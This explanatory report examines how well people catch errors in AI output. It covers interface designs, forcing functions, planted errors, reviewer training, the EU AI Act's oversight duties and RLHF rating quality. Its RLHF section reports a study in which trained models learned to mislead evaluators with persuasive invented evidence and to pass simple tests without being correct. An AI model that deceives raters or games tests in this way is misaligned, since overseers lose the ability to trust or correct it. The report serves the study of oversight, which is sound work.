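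A reviewer who sees only the three paragraphs may reject a correct entry because the supporting sentence is elsewhere in the article. For entries that listed or summarized information from several parts of an article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A product could avoid these mistaken rejections by showing the paragraphs first and letting the reader open the whole article.

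### Linking each claim to its passage

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a more detailed version of this idea for researchers. Their interface splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each to claims and evidence in the source papers. Clicking on a claim shows the match. Red cards list relevant points the AI left out, which could help people notice omissions that an ordinary link wouldn't reveal. The design targets *v* by making each check quicker, and *d* by putting the claim next to its evidence.

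They tested it with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions. Each participant used the new interface for one draft and a simpler one for the other. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the matching text from the source.

With the new interface, participants' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't edit the drafts more. Their final versions were about 75% the same as the AI's by the researchers' measure, compared with 73% with the simpler interface. Clicks on the source features rose from 8.3 to 12.5 per task, but people varied so much that this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Participants also rated the new interface as less usable, so the extra clicks could mean that it was confusing or needed more clicks to do the same job.

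The experiment counted changed words and didn't measure accuracy, so a participant who carefully confirmed every claim and changed nothing would look completely reliant on the AI. One who polished the style but left the errors in, like the doctors who edited faulty messages without fixing them, would look more independent.

The study was also a poor test of a tool meant for careful reading. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system responded slowly, and over half of them mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more" because they were short of time. The simpler interface already linked sentences to source text, so the study can't show whether such links are better than ordinary references.

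### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another design hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has made a decision. She has to look at the evidence to decide, and the AI's suggestion can't anchor her first judgement. This design mainly targets *d*.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on this arrangement. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half gave their own rating first, then saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system and chose to confirm or change it. The other half saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own rating. The AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. These are the shares who gave the correct rating in the third case:

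| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Rating when asked to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People were much more accurate before seeing the wrong assessment than after. Most of the judge-first group's advantage disappeared once they saw it, and the remaining difference of nine percentage points wasn't statistically significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had initially judged correctly abandoned their correct answer.

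Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 accepted the AI's rating. Another 32 ended with the correct rating, and the remaining 32 chose "medium". Choosing "medium" may be a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know how reliable the AI is. But it means a reviewer can reach the right answer alone and then give it up, which is closer to a failure of correction (*a*) than of detection.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries and used nine cases with clearer witness statements. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who hadn't yet seen its assessment again gave better ratings. When the statements pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen the assessment. But after those who judged first saw the assessment, only 31.3% of them were right in all three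 cases, almost the same as the 29.5% of people who saw it before judging.

The paper cites a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first or never saw it. The Spanish experiments may also have weakened the benefit of estimating first by asking people at the end to "confirm" or "modify" the AI's assessment, which made it the default even for people who had already given their own. A form that kept a person's first answer unless they changed it might preserve more of the benefit.

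The researchers suggest having a third person resolve disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. This would have exposed many of the wrong assessments but also created a lot of work. In the first experiment, only 35.1% of the judge-first group initially gave the correct rating in both cases where the AI was right, so the third person would have received many disagreements where the AI had made no mistake.

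### Making people stop and think

Judging first is one of several designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

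Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or decide for themselves first and then update their answer. These three forcing designs didn't produce significantly different results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
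| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion about which ingredient to replace, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which wasn't significant. The experiment recorded people's decisions but not how closely they looked at the photographs, so the improvement could have come from more checking or from better detection.

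Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed, even though people did much better when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right, and the figures imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forced reflection would reduce the total number of right answers if the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

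The forcing designs also made users less satisfied, but by less than their reputation suggests. Taken together, the three designs were rated as more complex than seeing the AI immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). People also said they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. They didn't find the task harder. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the three designs, although Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) write in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

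User satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design, because people who liked or trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that forced reflection helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the people most likely to accept a suggestion without thinking may gain least from it.

### Forced reflection on longer AI text

Later studies have tested forced reflection on AI writing, where a reviewer has much more to check than one ingredient. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people write model answers to staff questions, using a reference document and AI suggestions that were sometimes false. The forcing designs, such as having people write their own answer or read the document first, improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from false suggestions. Like the Spanish participants who had the right answer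 but settled on "medium", some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of questioning reviewers about an AI's plan for a writing task. Each of 214 people reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained an error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

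The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the "what if" group accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which was asked no questions. The paper's claim that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only as a ranking of the forcing designs.

The accuracy results are even harder to interpret. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw data, but in a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. The task results also reverse, with people less accurate on the tasks with errors in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. A coding mistake could explain both reversals. If the model was accidentally coded to predict inaccurate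 feedback, its results would support the assumptions questions. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Several of the 12 other people interviewed had skipped the plan or barely looked at the source material until the questions prompted them to go back. So the questions probably raised *v* for some people, but the main experiment doesn't show that this helped them catch more errors than the control group.

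### Which designs have the best evidence

Ranked by how well experiments support the claim that they reduce the number of wrong outputs people accept, the designs come out in this order:

1. **Source passages in place of an AI's justification.** The difference in errors caught was very large, and both groups opened the evidence. But this is one study of non-experts, and passages weren't clearly better than the full article.
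2. **Forced reflection.** It clearly helped people reject wrong suggestions in the meal task, but the studies of longer text didn't find a reliable reduction in overreliance compared with no intervention.
3. **Judging first.** Both Spanish experiments found that people judge better before seeing a wrong AI assessment. Neither found a significant improvement after they had seen it.
4. **Detailed links between claims and passages.** The only test here was small and didn't measure errors.
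5. **Uncertainty displays.** The medical experiment is larger and measured accuracy, but none of its displays improved it, and two had effects that could make review worse.

These effects were all measured in laboratory studies. Participants knew that their job was to judge or improve AI output, and in the studies that report an error rate, at least a quarter of that output was wrong. Users of a good commercial system see errors much less often, so a design would inconvenience them far more often than it helped them. A 30-second wait before each of 200 daily permission prompts would total 100 minutes, and many programmers would turn it off. Questions about a plan might be more practical, because they interrupt the user only once per job, and coding-agent users already reject plans far more often than single actions.

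There is much less evidence from deployed products. The Washington Post's experiment used real readers, but it compared AI answers with ordinary search results and did not test different ways of showing sources. Logs from the research assistant Asta show that users open the excerpts beside its claims, but the logs don't measure whether this helps them catch errors.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations to examine how links and other cues in an answer relate to whether the user's next message accepts, checks or challenges it. This captures behaviour outside the laboratory but misses checking done in another tab. Answers with links may also cover different topics from answers without them, so a difference in users' responses wouldn't show that the links caused it. A company could get clearer evidence by randomly assigning users to one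 of two designs and counting how many known errors each group stops.

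## Pay, responsibility, training and planted errors

Many organisations buy their AI tools and can't redesign the screens their reviewers use. They can still choose what to tell reviewers, how to train and pay them, how much work to give each one, and whether to test them by planting errors.

### Telling people they are responsible

The simplest measure is an extra paragraph of instructions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two such paragraphs on 93 people playing recruiters, about 90% of them full-time students. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it hadn't recognised. Participants could find these errors only by leaving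 the opening page and reading about individual applicants. The software recorded their time, clicks and pages visited.

Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

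| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Making people responsible had no significant effect on any measure of checking. The warning increased some of these measures, including the two in the table, but the warned group's choices weren't significantly better. The task was too easy to show much improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average.

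For the second job, the only significant increases in checking were in reading transcripts of a chatbot's personality interviews, which didn't reveal the errors. For the first job, the warned group spent 121 seconds on the main applicant pages, compared with 234 for the group with the basic description. Unless that is a misprint, it contradicts the paper's statement that every measure leaned towards more checking. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, against 3.72).

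The experiment also varied the opening page. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on that page (106 seconds against 181 for the first job, and 63 against 106 for the second). This is weak support for Kupfer and colleagues' recommendation to avoid such condensed scores, because one number takes less time to read than three, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in what they opened afterwards or in whom they chose.

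Accountability worked better in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in those simulations who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the automation more and made better decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability helps when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the result. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the participants in Kupfer and colleagues' own study expected to explain their reasoning, while those in the flight simulations answered for results.

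The effort a check takes may matter more. In the kind of simulation Skitka used, participants could check the aid by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, so a little extra motivation might be enough. The recruiters had to read several pages about each applicant. They were also already choosing well, and people in experiments tend to expect to be evaluated whatever they are told.

Accountability didn't reliably help professionals either. When Mosier and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In another flight simulation, cited by Kupfer and colleagues, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

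### Training people by letting the system fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failure. They trained 24 engineering students on the simulated spacecraft life-support system described earlier and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew.

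The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults during training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned group had learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from training.

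However, seeing the aid miss faults taught students to watch for missed faults, but not to question its diagnoses. Near the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Until then, both groups had been opening about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely when the aid raised no alarm. If the same is true of language models, a lawyer who has been caught out by an invented case may start looking up every citation but still accept a wrong summary of a real case.

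A short lesson without this kind of practice was less effective. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which students read for about four minutes, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

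| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored right suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions about whether to use a suggestion (calculated) | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Only the increase in ignoring correct suggestions was statistically significant. The students seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, probably because they could check a suggestion only by working through the puzzle, and the lesson didn't make that easier.

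The experiment had too few students to show that the lesson failed to reduce overreliance. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in wrong suggestions accepted to a 13-point rise. But Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which should have made the lesson look more effective. They cite two experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, but those used simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT.

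Longer practical training looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, some of whom attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and trying again. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, and some of the suggested prompts left out important information. After using one of these prompts, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores.

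The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Asking the same chatbot another question brings in no outside evidence, so this report doesn't count it as a check. The workshop didn't cover checking answers against other sources.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* both review older research. The first concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, and the second reports that attempts to counter it have had little success. Bahner and colleagues' results are consistent with the first conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposure to failures greatly reduced one kind of error, but two of the eleven or so exposed students still missed the tenth fault.

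### Fictitious bombs at the airport

Planted errors measure how many mistakes reviewers stop, and they may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested using planted errors this way for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now routinely use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the real bags on a security officer's screen. If the officer flags a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the planted image. EU rules require extra training for officers whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

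In the largest study of this system, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many planted threats each officer must see before the score is reliable. An officer who happens to get several easy images will look better than she is, and only a large number of images evens this out.

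They measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers and not luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

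So doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. The airport's data followed this formula closely. The table gives the average number of planted threats needed per officer and the corresponding number of bags at the airport's planting rate of 2.9%.

| Reliability | Planted threats per officer | Bags per officer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
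| 0.7 | 125 | 4,300 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 16,600 |

These numbers would be hard to reach in most offices. If 3% of items were planted errors, a programmer who answers 200 permission prompts a day would see 214 of them in about 36 working days, but a manager who approves ten briefings a week would need nearly 14 years. The exact numbers depend on how much reviewers differ, so they will vary between jobs, but individual scores are clearly practical only for people who make many small decisions. An organisation can still estimate the catch rate *c* for a whole team. If it plants 100 errors across the team and reviewers stop 50, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%.

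Officers' scores on planted threats do help predict whether they will catch real items. Airports also run covert tests in which people carry actual prohibited items through security, and Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a test. But officers found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted threats, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats.

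The scores also leave out false alarms, so an officer could raise her score by pressing the button more often. An employer who ties pay to catching planted errors needs to count how many correct outputs each reviewer rejects, too.

There is less evidence that planted threats make officers better at finding real ones. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the officers may have been learning to recognise the stored images. None of this research compares similar checkpoints with and without planted threats. The argument for planting threats relies mainly on the experiments, covered earlier, in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In those experiments, people still missed a larger share when a tenth of the images contained a target than when half did, so planting threats in 3% of bags would prevent only some of the extra misses.

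### How reviewers spot the planted ones

A planted error is useful only if it looks like a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 airport security officers rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For example, a threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems were much more common when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

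These figures probably overstate how often officers recognise planted images at work, because the researchers had spent an hour teaching the officers what to look for. When asked for their general impression, the officers said only 14% of the images looked artificial. Still, an officer who learns to look for flaws in the picture can score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large and representative collection of images. For AI output, mistakes the same system has actually made would be a good source of planted errors, since invented ones may be cruder. If an office always plants errors by changing one digit, its staff will soon get very good at noticing changed digits but may not get better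 at catching other mistakes.

### Known answers in crowd work and AI review

People who run online labelling jobs use a similar method. They mix in items whose answers they already know, and drop or refuse to pay workers who get too many wrong. This catches workers who answer at random, but it can miss those who confirm every answer a machine has filled in. If the machine is right on 19 of 20 test items, someone who clicks "confirm" every time scores 95%. Employers should therefore include some test items that show a wrong answer, and score those separately from the correct ones. They need both kinds, because a worker who rejects everything would get a perfect score if all the test items were wrong.

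Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in AI recruitment tools and pointing them out when people miss them. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests measuring how often people correct deliberately flawed AI suggestions. Neither work tested its proposal on people reviewing AI output in their jobs. Anthropic's trial comes closer, but it planted one dangerous command per session to measure the catch rate, so it can't show whether regular planting would raise that rate. To find out, an employer could plant errors for a random half of its reviewers for several months, then compare how many real errors each half missed.

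Anyone who plants errors has to make sure that the ones reviewers miss never take effect. The airport system removes the fictitious gun, and Anthropic's planted command never ran. Anyone who planted a false ridership figure in a briefing would need a reliable way to remove it before the council saw it.

Bainbridge's objection, that people stop trusting a system that fails more often, also applies to planted errors. Reviewers who think the AI made these errors will overestimate its error rate and may start rejecting good output, as Puppart and Aru's students did. Telling reviewers about each planted error right after their decision, as airports do, should limit this.

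### Paying for each error found

Planted errors also make it easier to pay people for checking. In the earlier example, where the AI was wrong 4% of the time, the manager needed a bonus of £75 for each correct output to make checking worthwhile.

Suppose her employer instead pays £75 for each error she stops. A check is worth the same to her, but she stops only half of the errors, so the employer pays out on 2% of outputs instead of nearly all of them. The average cost is £1.50 per output. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would have to pay £3,000 for each error she stops, but only once in 2,000 outputs, so the average cost would still be £1.50.

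Few people would work through 2,000 outputs for one uncertain payment. The manager would also have a strong reason to report errors that weren't there, so someone would have to rule on each report. Planted errors solve both problems. If 3% of outputs contain a planted error, paying her £100 for each one she stops is enough, and the employer already knows which reports are right. However, she may get good at finding the planted errors and pay less attention to other kinds.

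This is only arithmetic. The earlier experiments with AI output don't test it, because they paid people for accuracy and not for errors found. That includes the experiment in which a small bonus for annotators made no difference.

An employer could also set a quota, such as opening the source for one figure in five. Software can enforce the quota, but if the manager picks the figures at random and still stops half the errors in those she checks, she will stop only 10% of all errors. People can also open a source without absorbing what it says, as some of the students in the spacecraft simulation did.

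### Shorter shifts and slower work

The EU lets airport security officers examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, notes that this limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from research on baggage screening.

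In her own laboratory experiment, officers examined images for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Both groups kept up their performance, and the breaks made no difference. Working for longer changed how readily officers reported a threat and may have caused more distress.

A four-month field study then had officers at a European airport work in a separate room for up to an hour at a time. Officers detected fewer threats as a session went on only when they screened many images per minute. They also got faster and rejected fewer bags over time. Buser suggests that airports could extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes, though officers differed a lot in how long they worked, how long they wanted to work and how well they did.

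So pace may matter more than the length of a shift, although busy periods at an airport may also bring different kinds of bags. The airport officers had far more training than most people who review AI output, and the airport tested them with planted threats. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. An employer applying the airport findings to AI review could first limit how many outputs each person must approve per hour, and use planted errors to see whether the catch rate improves.

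## What the measured rates mean for oversight that relies on people

Many AI safety plans depend on a person to stop mistakes, but few include an estimate of how many that person will stop. That number depends on the checking, detection and correction rates (*v*, *d* and *a*). The table gives the main assumptions behind four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Checking (*v*) | Detection (*d*) | Correction (*a*) |
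|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires human oversight | Overseers who know about automation bias look at the evidence | They understand the system well enough to notice its errors | They have the time and authority to overrule it |
| Developers train models on human ratings | Raters can check each answer in the few minutes they have | Their mistakes are random and average out | A low rating costs them nothing |
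| AI critics or debaters help a human judge | The AI finds the relevant evidence | A true answer is easier to defend than a false one | The judge changes her mind only for good reasons |
| A user signs off an agent's actions | She reads every permission prompt | The danger is visible in the prompt | She is willing to interrupt her own work |

The assumption about low ratings is probably the safest. Most of the others have failed in at least one experiment.

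### Adding reviewers and auditing samples

If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation can add more. Suppose each reviewer stops a share *c* of errors, any one of them can stop an output, and they miss errors independently. Then *n* reviewers stop

*1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Three such reviewers, deciding independently and each able to block a command, would stop 1 − 0.864³, or about 35%. It would take 15 to match the automated check's 89%. If two of the three had to object to block a command, they would stop only 5%. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, three who can each block an output will reject 14% of them.

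The assumption that reviewers catch errors independently of one another is doubtful. Suppose a fifth of errors are easy and each reviewer stops 60% of them, while the rest are hard and each reviewer stops 2%. One reviewer still stops 13.6% overall, but three stop only 23% and fifteen only 41%, because the extra reviewers mostly find the same easy errors again. If everyone misses the same errors, three reviewers are no better than one. People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague will also check.

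An option that takes less work is to check a random sample properly. Suppose an office produces 20 bad outputs in a month, and an auditor checks 5% of all outputs and reports half of the bad ones she examines (*d × a* = 0.5). She has a 2.5% chance of reporting each bad output, so her chance of reporting at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Perfect detection and reporting would raise that to 64%. With *d × a* still at 0.5, she would have to check about 28% of outputs to have a 95% chance of reporting at least one.

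If there were 200 bad outputs, the same 5% audit would almost certainly find at least one. Audits therefore work well for recurring faults, since finding one instance can prompt a search for the rest. They are a poor defence against a single disastrous output, which the auditor would report only one time in 40, and usually after someone had acted on it.

### A legal duty to oversee

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that they may trust the system too readily, a tendency the article calls automation bias (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

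These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

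Warning reviewers is a weak way to raise *v* or *d*. In Bahner and colleagues' study, most students who had received only a warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, a warning didn't lead recruiters to choose significantly better applicants.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for making providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, without adequately addressing how design and working context cause it. It also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases each overseer must clear in an hour.

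The duty to make oversight effective could make more difference, for example if it led providers to show evidence beside each output. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so an organisation can't tell whether it complies just by measuring *c*.

Article 14 is more specific about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each independently rejected 40% of false matches, together they would reject 64%. Working separately helps keep their judgements independent, but both start from the match the machine proposed, so they may still make the same mistakes.

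In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a bad algorithm, point to the official who reviews its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

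The Cigna case fits this argument well, although Cigna is a private company. Requiring a doctor's review made the process look medical while *v* was close to zero.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that a weak check is better than none. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the faulty ones, and without that review those would have gone through too. This is a good reason to keep existing reviewers, but it doesn't answer Green's main point. If officials approve a system only because they expect reviewers to catch its errors, and reviewers catch only a third, the public may be worse off than if the agency had never bought the system.

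Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned human review works. One way to get that evidence is to plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. But public review can also become a formality, and a catch rate measured before adoption may fall once reviewers are used to the task.

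### Training models on human ratings

Developers also use human judgement to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that sound convincing, the model can learn to sound convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,800 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it. This table shows how often these reviewers approved wrong outputs.

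| Task and source of the training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their answers. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. So the fall was mainly in *d*. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more persuasive invented evidence, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

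Averaging many ratings wouldn't have solved this, because when most evaluators accept a wrong answer, a majority vote is even more likely to accept it than a single evaluator. In the first row of the table, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after it. If five people judged each answer independently and every wrong answer were equally hard, a majority would reject about 67% before and 23% after.

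The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in current models, because its models were tiny by today's standards and its time limits were tight. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks. That model had no human ratings to learn from. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, as a stand-in for human judgement, so it learned to pass simple tests. The best evidence that bad ratings were to blame is that when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

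Researchers have since questioned whether the ratings mean much. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in two datasets who had rated the same or similar material more than once. A person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

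Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency biases results rather than averaging out.

However, the scale itself may explain part of that pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency would go together even if she read nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better model. Many of these ratings also have no right answer, unlike Wen and colleagues' questions. Still, the data show that a single rating is an unreliable measure of what a person thinks, even before any model has learned to exploit it.

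Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people still judge what counts as harmful or acceptable, which is where they found the inconsistency. They also mention the reply that human ratings matter less as developers train models on results a computer can verify, such as a correct proof. Such training does remove the human rater from some tasks.

### Judges with AI help

AI might help people judge answers they can't judge unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. Paid raters and an AI fact-checker each judged whether the sentences were accurate.

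| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but on those 280 sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Sending these sentences to people therefore improved overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

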